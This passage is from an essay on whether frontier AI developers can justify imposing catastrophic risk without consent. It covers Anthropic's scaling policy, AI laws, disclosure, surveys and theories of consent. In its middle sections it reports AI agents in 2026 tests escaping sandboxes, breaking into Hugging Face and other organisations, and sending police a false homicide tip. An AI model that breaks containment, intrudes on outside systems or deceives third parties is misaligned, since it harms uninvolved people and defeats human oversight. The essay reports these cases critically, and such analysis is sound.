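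The conditions for stopping depend mostly on competitors. Anthropic promises to delay a model that could automate AI research if it is clearly ahead, or if all its relevant rivals have strong protections and Anthropic does not. In the first case, the promise lapses if Anthropic loses its lead. If one careless rival is close behind, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. A person who led the February rewrite conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the earlier policy had made it easy to think Anthropic would pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

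The framework requires a full outside review only if a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that outsiders would need. The trustees may request a review at other times, but according to Mowshowitz's commentary, they had not done so for the August report. The chief executive and another company official normally make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate.

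Outside reviewers can still make a difference. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to change its public February report in response to the review. Mowshowitz was sceptical of Risk Reports until he read the August one, in which he found a lot of new and sometimes alarming information.

A justification published after people have started using a model can't help anyone decide whether to allow that use. A critic argued in *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* that some of the company's partners received Claude Mythos Preview before Anthropic published the analysis its rules then required.

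### What the law adds

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* observes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. This helps explain why the laws have some of the same gaps.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks and incident reports from 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

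Under California's SB 53, a risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. British regulators set a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents of close to this size, but SB 53 sets no limit on the probability. A developer could therefore follow its published framework perfectly, and pass an audit that only checked it against that framework, while imposing a risk that Britain would not allow a chemical works to impose.

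The EU's code of practice, which developers can choose to sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closer to requiring a justification. Signatories must decide whether each systemic risk (the risk of a large-scale harm such as loss of control) is acceptable, and must not proceed if it isn't. Ziosi and colleagues note that signatories must also give their reasons for deploying a model. But each developer proposes its own test of what is acceptable, and the full report goes to the EU's AI Office rather than to the people at risk.

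| Item | Anthropic's framework | EU code | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk estimate | Yes, but not for its whole plan | For each systemic risk | The developer's own assessment |
| No safer route | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Who gains and loses | Benefits to the world as a whole | Missing | Missing |
| Safeguards | Detailed | Required | Developers must publish them |
| Conditions for stopping | Mostly depend on rivals | The developer must stop if it finds the risk unacceptable | No general rule |
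| Independent checking | Required in some cases | Required, with exceptions | Audits in Illinois from 2028 |
| Remedies | Missing | Missing | Fines, but no compensation scheme |

### Evidence that could fill the gaps

A developer could make its risk estimates more credible by first forecasting events common enough to check. Before each release, it could publish its estimate of the chance that the model will break into an outside system within six months, and later report what happened. After enough forecasts, outsiders could see whether events the developer called 5% likely had happened about one time in 20. A bad record would be a strong reason to distrust the developer's estimate of extinction risk, though a good record would not prove that estimate right.

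To show that safer systems would not be enough, a developer could give the same medical problems to a frontier model and to specialised systems, and have outside scientists compare the results. If the specialised systems did as well, saving dying patients would no longer be a reason to build superintelligence. The developer could also forecast when new treatments would reach each country and at what price, and commit to those terms by contract. That would give the farmer in Malawi a firmer assurance than an estimate of the average benefit.

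Present disclosures lack evidence that a developer would stop. To provide it, a developer would have to set a threshold at which it will stop whatever its rivals do, and give an outsider enough access to tell when a model reaches it. A company that believes the race makes such a promise dangerous could at least publish the highest risk at which it would keep racing. Without such a figure, no estimate of the danger can count against continuing.

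Insurance would be a practical test of whether a developer could compensate the people it harmed. American nuclear operators must carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund for accidents. If insurers covered a frontier developer for, say, $50 billion of damage to other people, victims would know there was money to compensate them. The premium would also give the public an estimate of the risk from an insurer that would lose money if it set the premium too low. Insurance can't cover extinction, so for that risk a developer would have to offer a far lower probability instead of a remedy.

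## Who must receive the justification

A developer with all this evidence would still have to decide whom to give it to and what those people could do with it. The owner of a chemical works, for example, could post a safety report to the neighbours, hold a meeting where they could question the engineers, or let them vote on whether the plant opens. Each gives the neighbours a justification, but only the vote lets them reject it.

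| Recipient | Who would include them | What receiving a justification would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Each person at risk | Defenders of consent; contractualists | A right to refuse, or reasons that nobody could reasonably reject |
| Citizens of the developer's country | Defenders of public reason | Evidence they can examine, and a vote |
| Elected representatives | Lazar and Pascal | Power to question executives and to ban the work |
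| Expert regulators | Himmelreich; sponsors of licensing bills | Access to the models, and power to block them |
| People abroad | Häggström; Morrow and colleagues | A say through their own governments |
| Children | Contractualists | An adult who can question and refuse for them |
| Future people | Kumar | A trustee who speaks for them |

### From everyone at risk to a single regulator

Defenders of consent would let each person refuse the risk. Scanlon's test requires only that a principle be justifiable to each person, and a developer could check this without talking to anyone. On the expected-benefit view, a developer owes nobody an explanation for its own sake, but it should publish its reasoning if outsiders would find mistakes in it.

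The philosopher Rainer Forst argues in *The Right to Justification* (2012) that people are entitled to demand reasons from those who hold power over them. If he is right, a developer can't just imagine people's objections and answer those. Developers should also let people speak for themselves because they may guess the objections wrong. Harvard's researchers might have guessed that the Saami would worry about the safety of the balloon, but the Saami Council objected to the whole idea of managing the climate.

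Eight billion people can't each question a company, so somebody has to do it for them. Legislators can summon executives and demand documents, and voters can remove legislators who do this badly. Few legislators can judge a technical argument for themselves, but a regulator with its own testers can, and it can also read evidence that would be dangerous to publish.

Regulators are well suited to checking a justification but shouldn't be its only audience, because they can understand a danger without explaining it to anyone else. Saeri and colleagues describe a "moral hazard" when the people most vulnerable to a risk are not the ones best placed to reduce it. If only developers and officials hear the justification, the people with the most to lose have no way to challenge it.

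### People abroad, children and future people

Many democratic theorists think everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that this principle implies giving nearly everyone a vote on nearly everything, since almost any decision might affect almost anyone. That implication sounds much less absurd for a decision that might kill everyone than for a town's parking rules.

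Governments already have a way to include foreigners without giving them a vote. Under the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty, countries must notify their neighbours about projects likely to cause serious environmental damage across a border, and let people there comment. The neighbours can't veto the project. A similar treaty for frontier AI would have to include every country. It would let Malawi's government question a developer's evidence before a training run, which is well short of a right to refuse but more than the farmer there has now.

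More than a quarter of the people alive are under 18, and most of them would lose more years to extinction than their parents would. Contractualists can count children's complaints directly, because children have a standpoint even if they can't argue for it. If consent is required, a parent would have to give it, but medical research rules limit the risks a parent may accept for a child. American rules generally bar parents from enrolling a healthy child in research that offers the child no benefit unless the risk is about as low as that of everyday life. A developer could reply that AI will benefit children too, but it would have to show this for healthy children in particular, who need cures less than the patients it usually mentions.

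Developers can't justify their decisions to people who don't exist yet, but someone can question developers on those people's behalf. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner, who reviews how public bodies' decisions affect later generations and makes recommendations, but can't block decisions. A similar official could examine a developer's plans. Such a role is easiest to defend for disasters that leave survivors, such as a permanent dictatorship, because later generations would suffer the results. It is harder to defend for extinction, because there would be no later generations to represent.

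### Outsiders who found out afterwards

In the summer of 2026, AI models being tested by OpenAI and Anthropic affected outsiders whom nobody had consulted. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the main part of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, calling it "different from anything we had handled before" (quoted in Bailey, 2026, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*).

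The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly by then.

The agents obtained some of Hugging Face's internal data, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also reached more organisations than OpenAI first reported, including customers of other AI hosting services (ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026)). In August, OpenAI let two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, publish their own analysis. This gave outsiders a real chance to question OpenAI's account, although OpenAI limited the analysis to one week in July.

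Some victims can't raise the alarm themselves. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Two of the three hadn't noticed (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*), so they depended entirely on Anthropic to tell them.

The Philadelphia police were in the same position. On 18 July, Claude sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder during a test that had it invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police still pointed out that such cases involve "real victims, grieving families".

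Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip and two days before it published a report on this and similar cases (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). The police complained that they had heard nothing for months (Landymore, *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, 2026). But Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). If so, it was unaware of the tip for most of the delay and told the police within about three weeks of finding out. A legal deadline that started when the company discovered an incident would have made little difference.

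In another case, Claude submitted forms to a government website that Anthropic did not name. Anthropic says it notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. The agency can therefore ask questions, but the people who use its website don't know that it was the one involved.

Asking first would have been practical in Philadelphia, though it is not for the risk of extinction. Anthropic could have tested Claude on copies of websites, or on sites whose owners had agreed. It is harder to ask people about a break-in that nobody planned, but a developer can tell outsiders beforehand what it is testing and how it will contain the model, and monitor the model closely enough to warn them quickly if containment fails.

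### Candour about private fears

A warning helps people only if it matches what the developer believes. Jacob Coxon accuses executives of softening in public what they fear in private, which seems truer of some than of others. Hajdari notes that Dario Amodei has publicly warned of a "totalitarian nightmare" and said that superintelligence would "test us as a species", while Sam Altman has kept a more measured tone. Evan Hubinger posted his estimate publicly on social media.

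Developers can describe a risk in frightening words and still disclose less than they would by giving a number. Someone told that superintelligence will "test us as a species" might imagine a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster or a one-in-three chance. Suppose an executive tells legislators that the risk of extinction is 1% but privately believes it is 10%. For a person with 40 years left to live, the expected loss is about five months at 1% and four years at 10%. A person who accepts a 1% risk has not accepted the 10% risk that the executive thinks they face.

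Outsiders can't check what an executive privately believes, but a company could poll its staff anonymously and publish the results. Anthropic already surveyed 1,334 employees about AI in August 2026. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the resulting report, lists five subjects: what AI will be able to do, how widely people will adopt it, how independently it will work, how much time it will save, and whether people who lose their jobs will find new ones. The survey would have tested Coxon's claim directly if it had also asked about the chance of catastrophe.

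### The case for secrecy

Governments also withhold information about AI. In early November 2026, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing new models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Five senators had already complained that the testing standards were opaque.

There are sensible reasons for some secrecy. A detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen could help someone else design one, and a developer that knows the test questions can train a model to pass them. Companies may also show officials less if their rivals can read the results. Officials may fear that an alarming estimate would cause panic, especially if the estimate later proved wrong.

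The security argument justifies withholding methods, but not conclusions. The biosecurity board that first reviewed the ferret experiments recommended that journals publish the conclusions but leave out the methods. A government could likewise publish which dangers it tests for, what result would make it block a model, and who decides, while keeping the test questions secret. Trade secrets justify withholding even less, because a company's commercial interest in its training methods is no reason to hide how dangerous the finished model is. Where it is hard to explain the danger without revealing the training methods, independent reviewers could read the full evidence in confidence and publish their verdict.

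Alarm is the weakest of these reasons. It depends on ordinary people overreacting to risks that experts accept calmly. The public has tended to fear nuclear power more than experts do. But *Artificial General Intelligence, Existential Risk, and Human Risk Perception* (Mandel, 2023) cites surveys in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and 912 college graduates put it at 2%. Graduates are not the whole public, and opinion may have changed since. Still, there is little sign that people need protecting from the experts' estimates. If an estimate would make people demand that a company stop, that is a reason to let them see it.

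In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that citizens can accept secrets if they have been able to debate openly what officials may keep secret and why. Secret test questions could easily meet this standard, but a secret framework makes that debate difficult because people don't know what kind of information the government is withholding.

### What people tell pollsters

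Surveys can show which of the developers' reasons the public shares and whom it would trust to judge those reasons. 凤凰网's *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (June 2026) reported on Anthropic's survey of 51,993 Americans, weighted by age, sex, education and race. When asked to choose three hopes for AI from a list of 17, 48% included curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, the most popular choice. When asked about 20 possible harms, 64% worried about losing jobs to AI, and respondents worried much more about misuse than about AI acting on its own.

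In Leodex's *Anthropic Survey*, only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make decisions about AI, while 43% trusted independent experts. About 71% wanted regulation. The 15% figure is easier to believe because Anthropic had little to gain from publishing it. The answers suggest that many Americans want what the developers promise but don't want the developers to decide how to pursue it.

Most surveys cover AI in general, but *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert-Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports a more specific one. Of the 2,000 American adults surveyed, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for this position, and few people would object to requiring safety, so the result is stronger evidence of unease than of support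 for a particular law.

Other American surveys found unease. When Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, asked people to choose between two statements, 64% chose the one saying that AI, by replacing people in most tasks, would "undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life". The other 36% chose the one saying that freeing people from routine tasks would let them "find greater purpose and meaning in life". In October 2026, more than 7,300 adults responded to six statements about AI, and their overall score was 42 out of 100, which is slightly negative (Berkowitz (2026), in *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*).

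Opinion about AI varies a great deal between countries. For *How People Around the World View AI*, the Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed Americans and 28,333 adults in 24 other countries about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited and 16% were more excited than concerned. Half of Americans were more concerned, compared with 16% of South Koreans, so an American majority can't represent everyone else. The survey covered Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa but not Malawi.

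Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* drew on interviews in 159 countries, but only with people who used Claude. Non-users may see AI differently. In Anthropic's American survey, 70% of people who don't use AI at all worried about job loss, compared with 54% of those who use it at work every day. A developer that consults only its customers will hear less from people who bear the risk without using the product.

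### Staff and public expect different futures

In September 2025, the podcast host Robert Wiblin interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, about a "night and day" gap between an anxious American public and optimistic AI experts. Anthropic later measured a similar gap by asking its own employees and 10,980 American adults many of the same questions (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026, *The AI expectations gap*). Among the employees, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. Over half of the employees thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, but only 5% of American workers expected this of their own work.

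In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. According to the Korean summary, Sacher and colleagues think the groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, not in their theories of the labour market. They also used an economic model to calculate the growth each person's answers implied for the American economy in 2030. The median was 17.1% for the staff and 5.4% for the public, and different beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to that gap.

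The polling company surveyed the public through an online panel that people choose to join, so it missed adults who don't use the internet. The analysis also excluded the 12% to 21% of public respondents, depending on the question, who answered "don't know". Counting them lowers the 39% to between 31% and 34%. The employees had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions. When the company surveyed 7,613 adults in September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery had risen to 44%, so opinion may be moving quite fast.

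This gap makes it hard to tell from people's approval or disapproval of AI what they think of the developers' plans. A respondent who welcomes AI may be picturing a better email assistant, while the company is preparing for a system that makes most employees unnecessary. The developer's own employees could be wrong about what is coming, but the developer still has to explain what it expects to build before it can learn what people think of it.

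Even a well-informed survey answer doesn't authorise anything, because respondents usually don't know that anyone might treat it as permission. But surveys can test a developer's claim that the public wants it to go ahead, and the 15% figure counts against that claim.

### Informing people before asking them

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what people would think if they knew more. Randomly selected people answer a survey, read balanced briefing papers, question experts and discuss the issue in small groups. They then answer the same survey again. A control group that receives no briefing shows whether opinions would have changed anyway.

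In 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab organised a public deliberation on AI with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. As in the consultations by OpenAI and Anthropic, participants discussed how chatbots should treat their users but not whether anyone should build superintelligence.

The British volunteers accepted the SPICE trial but disliked the idea of cooling the planet. A one-line survey question about geoengineering would have missed that distinction, which is why the harder question would be worth putting to a panel. A panel on AI could similarly approve of specialised medical systems and reject superintelligence. Its members could also say how large a risk of extinction they would accept for a given benefit, and how long they would wait for a safer version. Their answers would help test the opposite guesses that Decker and Häggström made.

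In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against giving such panels the final decision, because everyone else would have to defer blindly to people they didn't choose, after a discussion they took no part in. Her objection is strongest if a panel approves the risk, since its members would be accepting that risk for billions of others. A panel can still show developers and voters which arguments people find convincing after examining them closely. If 1,000 randomly chosen people from ten countries heard the best case for accepting a 2% risk of extinction and most of them rejected it, a developer that went ahead would have to explain what the panel had missed.

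## Whether a justification can stand in for consent

Even if the developer explained clearly what the panel had missed, the panel's members might still say no. Some people think a good enough explanation would let the developer go ahead anyway. Others think the developer may already have a kind of consent that nobody has to ask for.

Wong, writing about geoengineering, distinguishes three kinds of consent. Explicit consent is the informed consent that doctors seek from patients. Implied consent is agreement that others infer from what a person does. Hypothetical consent is the agreement a person would give under certain conditions. Developers would find the last two much easier to get, because neither requires them to ask anyone.

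### A yes from everyone

Sven Ove Hansson worried that one objector could block everything. Even without that danger, it would be hard to get valid explicit consent to frontier AI. Wong notes that consent is invalid if it comes from ignorance, incompetence, coercion or manipulation. No developer can tell people the odds, but this ignorance need not make their consent invalid if the developer admits what it doesn't know. Volunteers in the first human trial of a drug also agree to unknown risks, and their consent is valid if the doctors are open about what they don't know.

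Making the choice voluntary is harder, because nobody can opt out of superintelligence as a volunteer can opt out of a drug trial. Someone who expects the companies to continue regardless may agree only in the hope of better terms. To find out whether people really agree, a developer would have to ask them whether they would stop the work if they could.

Wong argues that the demand for explicit consent comes from one ideal of democracy, in which everyone affected takes part directly. People with other political ideals may prefer another kind of consent, so Wong does not conclude that every decision without explicit consent is illegitimate. Steve Rayner, who helped write the Oxford Principles, suggested that explicit consent suits direct democracy, implied consent suits markets, and hypothetical consent suits hierarchies.

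Rayner's suggestion also shows why it matters who chooses the kind of consent. A company with millions of subscribers will want to count them as supporters, while officials who are used to deciding for others will ask what a reasonable person would accept. Developers are poorly suited to choose because they can pick whichever kind they already have.

### Whether using a chatbot counts as consent

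ChatGPT had 100 million users about two months after its launch. Some people take such figures as proof that the public consents to what AI companies are doing. The figures do show that many people wanted the product, and most of them signed up freely.

But many users know little about how the companies build these systems or what burdens the systems place on other people. Some use them mainly because they fear falling behind at work, much as people stay on social media they wish nobody had invented. Consent also covers only what a person agreed to. In the Prindle Institute's example, lending someone a car for an errand does not authorise every journey. Someone who asks a chatbot for a shopping list has at most agreed to the chatbot. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) points out that companies such as OpenAI and Meta want to go further and build superintelligence.

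It is hard to treat using a chatbot as agreement to the risk of an AI catastrophe when people who don't use one face the same risk. A user who cancels in protest is still almost exactly as likely to die in such a catastrophe. Some users probably know that their subscriptions help pay for the next model, and they may share responsibility for what the company builds, but they can't consent for people who have never used a chatbot.

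Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* complains that the companies never asked people whether they wanted chatbots. Many people use them, which partly answers that complaint, but only as it applies to chatbots.

Another way to infer consent is to look for a similar risk that people already accept. Wong cites the engineer Chauncey Starr, who compared technologies this way in 1969. Driving is the obvious comparison for AI. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, or roughly one American in 8,500. Evan Hubinger's estimate for AI, about one in 100 a year, is some 85 times higher, so accepting the risk of driving would not imply accepting the risk from AI.

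A developer with a much lower estimate could pass this test, but Starr's own findings make the comparison doubtful. He estimated that people accept risks they choose about 1,000 times as readily as risks others impose on them. The risks someone accepts when skiing are therefore weak evidence of the risks they would accept from a company.

Wong also objects that the method requires an objective measure of risk, which nobody has when the probabilities are unknown. It assumes, too, that people's values stay the same over time and carry over from one part of life to another. Even if these conditions were met, the experts who made the comparison would effectively be deciding for everyone else. In frontier AI, many of those experts work for the developers.

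### What people would have agreed to

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Any good reasons someone would have had to agree to a rule may also be reasons to enforce it, but in Dworkin's view the imagined agreement adds nothing to them.

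Suppose a developer says that any rational person would accept a 2% risk of extinction in return for a cure for cancer. On Dworkin's view, the developer should argue directly that the cure is worth the risk. If that argument fails, imagining that people would agree to the risk doesn't justify it.

Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, accepts part of this objection. If a stranger weeds someone's garden and then demands $25, the owner owes nothing, even if the owner would have agreed to that price beforehand. So hypothetical consent can't justify forcing anyone to do anything, but Stark argues that it can show which principles are justified. If a procedure is fair, a principle can be just because suitably described people would choose it under that procedure, and no separate argument for its justice is needed.

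Stark's defence works better for Rawls than it would for a developer, who has already begun exposing people to risk without their consent. Whether hypothetical people would consent also depends on how one describes them. In Charles Jones's model, equally rational people would accept a 35% risk of extinction or only a 1.9% risk, depending on how quickly extra wealth loses its value to them, so a developer could get either answer by choosing which people to imagine.

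Rawls and Thomas Nagel suggested that a society whose principles everyone has reason to accept comes close to being voluntary. Stark thinks this is misleading. If doctors operate on a patient against her will, she has not had surgery voluntarily, even if she had good reasons to have it.

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, describes a case in which hypothetical consent does seem to add something. Two unconscious patients will die without a blood transfusion, and both have equally good reasons to go on living. One is a Christian Scientist who would refuse the transfusion on religious grounds. Enoch thinks her doctors have a reason to hesitate that the other patient's doctors lack. They have this reason because she would refuse out of a commitment central to her life, whether or not they share her religion. The same would be true if she were a Jehovah's Witness.

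Enoch contrasts her with a patient who would refuse only because he is afraid of needles and wishes he weren't. Giving him blood while he is unconscious seems much easier to defend, because it overrides a fear he doesn't regard as part of who he is.

Suppose two women have the same illness, the same life expectancy and the same chance that superintelligence would cure them. One would accept a 5% risk that it would kill her grandchildren in return for that chance, and the other would rather die. Nick Bostrom's simple calculation treats them alike because it counts only years of life. Considering what each would agree to reveals the difference. But both women are able to answer, so it is best to ask them rather than guess.

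Enoch explains the limits of hypothetical consent by separating two parts of autonomy: nonalienation, which is living by one's deepest commitments, and sovereignty, which is having the final say over certain matters. Hypothetical consent can help protect a person's commitments, but it can't replace their final say. In his example of sovereignty, his daughter won't pass him the salt because she worries about his health. If he insists, the decision is his, even if he would agree with her after thinking it over.

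Enoch thinks people care especially about who makes political decisions. A dictatorship that governed exactly according to its subjects' deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship. He therefore calls attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent "hopeless".

Building superintelligence could change the terms on which everyone lives, so it resembles a political decision much more than a medical one. If a developer could prove that every adult on Earth would welcome the gamble after enough reflection, it would have a strong answer to the charge that it was overriding what people care about. But it would still have made a decision that belonged to other people. Hypothetical consent is more useful for babies, who can't yet decide for themselves, though someone other than the developer should judge what they would want.

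### When doctors may experiment without asking

American law lets researchers put some people at serious risk without their consent. The Common Rule, the usual federal policy on human research, allows a waiver of consent only when the risk is minimal, according to Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*. But since 1996, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has allowed an exception for testing emergency treatments on people who cannot agree to them, such as unconscious car crash victims.

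The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* sets out the conditions for doing emergency research without informed consent. An ethics committee must find that a study meets all of them, and a doctor who is not taking part in the study must agree. The table compares these conditions with frontier AI today.

| Condition for emergency research | Frontier AI |
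|---|---|
| The subjects' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and a trial is needed to test the new one | True of some patients, but not of most people at risk |
| The subjects are too ill to consent, treatment can't wait for a representative, and nobody can tell beforehand who will need it | Most adults can answer, and most people have a government that could answer for them |
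| The study may directly benefit the subjects, and animal or other early studies support this | Plausible for dying patients, but nobody can yet study a superintelligence |
| The risks are reasonable given the subjects' condition and the alternatives | Hard to show for a healthy child |
| Researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver | A vote or a treaty would be slow, but possible |
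| Researchers try to reach a representative who can consent, or a relative who can object | No equivalent |
| Researchers consult the communities involved and disclose the plans, risks and expected benefits beforehand | Companies have consulted people about chatbots, but not about building superintelligence |
| Researchers publish the results | Companies publish some test results and incident reports |
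| An independent committee oversees the data | Some companies admit outside evaluators, who can't stop the work |
| Subjects learn of their inclusion as soon as possible and may leave at any time | Nobody can leave |

A defender of going ahead without consent could use Bostrom's comparison with surgery to argue that everyone is a patient, because everyone is going to die. But someone with 40 years left to live has time to be asked. The defender could also argue that asking eight billion people is as impractical as asking an unconscious patient. When a patient can't be asked, the regulations have researchers look for someone who can speak for them, and developers have not tried the equivalent.

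The exception also doesn't let researchers overrule a refusal. In *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), the FDA said it would not consider allowing a waiver where people would refuse if asked. The Future of Life Institute's survey suggests that many Americans would refuse superhuman AI for now, so a developer who wanted a similar exception would first have to show that most people would not refuse.

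The Indian Health Service, which provides health care to Native Americans, raised the related problem that some minority and poor communities distrust medical research, so waiving consent there would enrol more people against their will. The FDA accepted the point and said that a community could stay out of a study without any injustice. It also encouraged researchers to help individuals refuse in advance, and commenters had suggested medical bracelets for this purpose. People can't opt out of an AI catastrophe in this way.

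Sixteen of the roughly 90 comments on the proposed rule opposed it, and some compared it to experiments in Nazi Germany. The agency replied that doctors already treat unconscious patients without asking them, so enrolling them in a trial without consent takes little choice away from them. Frontier developers can't make this argument to healthy people, who would not face the danger if nobody built the technology.

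Researchers have also disagreed about when the emergency ends. In a trial between 2004 and 2006, American ambulance crews gave some badly bleeding patients a blood substitute called PolyHeme. Ambulances rarely carried blood, so there was a good case for trying a substitute on the way to hospital. But the trial continued for up to 12 hours after patients arrived, and critics argued that the emergency exception to consent no longer applied once doctors had real blood to give them. By the same reasoning, if a specialised medical AI could find the same cures as superintelligence, the need for those cures would not justify exposing people to the risks of superintelligence without their consent.

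If an ethics committee rejects an emergency study, the sponsor must tell the FDA and any other committee reviewing a similar study by the same sponsor. A similar rule could be useful for AI because regulators in one country would know when another country had turned down a training run, so the developer could not quietly look for a more lenient regulator.

### Good reasons from someone nobody can stop

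Imagine a village below a dam whose owner is careful, publishes an excellent safety report every year and pays for any flood damage. The owner can still raise the water level at any time, and nobody in the village can prevent it. The villagers may have no complaint about the risk itself, but their safety depends on the owner's goodwill.

Philosophers call unchecked power over another person domination. Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm argue in *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022) that exposing people to risk can be wrong because it subjects them to domination. Patrick Taylor Smith has raised a similar objection to solar geoengineering, which could let a few people control the climate that everyone else depends on.

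The objection applies well to frontier AI. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause training if its safeguards fell behind, it gave reasons, some of them sensible, but the people the promise protected had no way to make the company keep it. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that talk of catastrophe has let the builders of AI present themselves as humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that concentrates decisions in their hands. Even if these developers are sincere and competent, everyone else depends on them staying that way.

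Every driver has this sort of power over pedestrians, as a developer might reply, but a driver can lose their licence or go to prison, and pedestrians can vote for the people who make the traffic laws. The objection to domination applies only to power over other people that they have no means of checking. It therefore doesn't rule out every risk, and so doesn't bring back the problem of paralysis.

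The usual remedy is an accountable institution. Suppose the village elects a council, and the council appoints an inspector who can order the owner to lower the water. The dam is no safer on the day the inspector starts work, but the villagers now have some control over it. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argues that people who share control of their government equally can lose a vote without being dominated. They can regard the result as bad luck, because nobody else's will has simply been imposed on them.

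This seems to be the best answer to the objection. It changes the purpose of a justification, because the inspector can now reject the owner's safety report. A villager who voted against the dam still hasn't consented to it, but the owner can no longer decide alone what risk the villager bears.

For AI, such an institution would need the power to block a training run before it began. Voters normally punish a government after it makes a mistake, but they could not do so after human extinction. The institution would also have to remain stronger than the companies it supervised, which might be difficult if one of them had built a superintelligence.

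If the only regulator were American, the farmer in Malawi would depend on a foreign government instead of a company. That is a reason to want an international body as well, but a national regulator could still stop a developer that nobody can stop now.

### Consenting to a procedure, by proxy or for a limited time

People can also consent to how a decision will be made. Someone who gives blood to a research bank may agree once to let an ethics committee approve future studies of the sample. Wong calls this broad consent and notes that philosophers disagree about whether it is genuine consent. Wong suggests that Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer's change of view could be read as saying that people would consent to an institution and let it decide about geoengineering.

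Countries could hold referendums on a treaty creating an agency to license frontier AI models. A voter who supported an agency to test chatbots for bias would not have agreed to let it accept a 2% risk of extinction, so the treaty would need to state the highest risk the agency could allow.

Sometimes a representative consents on someone's behalf. In emergency research, a wife who answers for her unconscious husband has to consider only his interests. A government answers for people whose interests may conflict, such as a dying patient and a healthy child, and may also be weighing military advantage or its share of the profits. Its consent is therefore much weaker evidence of what any one citizen would accept. It is still worth having, particularly if the government has to defend its decision in public and face an election.

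Neither arrangement lets people change their minds unless it includes a way to withdraw permission. A licence for frontier development could expire after a year unless elected representatives renewed it. If Hubinger's 10% risk were spread evenly over the decade and people withdrew their permission after two years, they would have faced a risk of about 2%. The risk would be lower if, as Hubinger expects, most of the danger comes from later, more capable systems.

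But withdrawing permission works only while the developer can still stop. The Prindle Institute imagines someone who tells an AI assistant to cancel a job after the assistant has sent the contractor a work order. Similarly, a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, or one that has escaped. An annual renewal could come too late, so representatives would need to decide again before each irreversible step.
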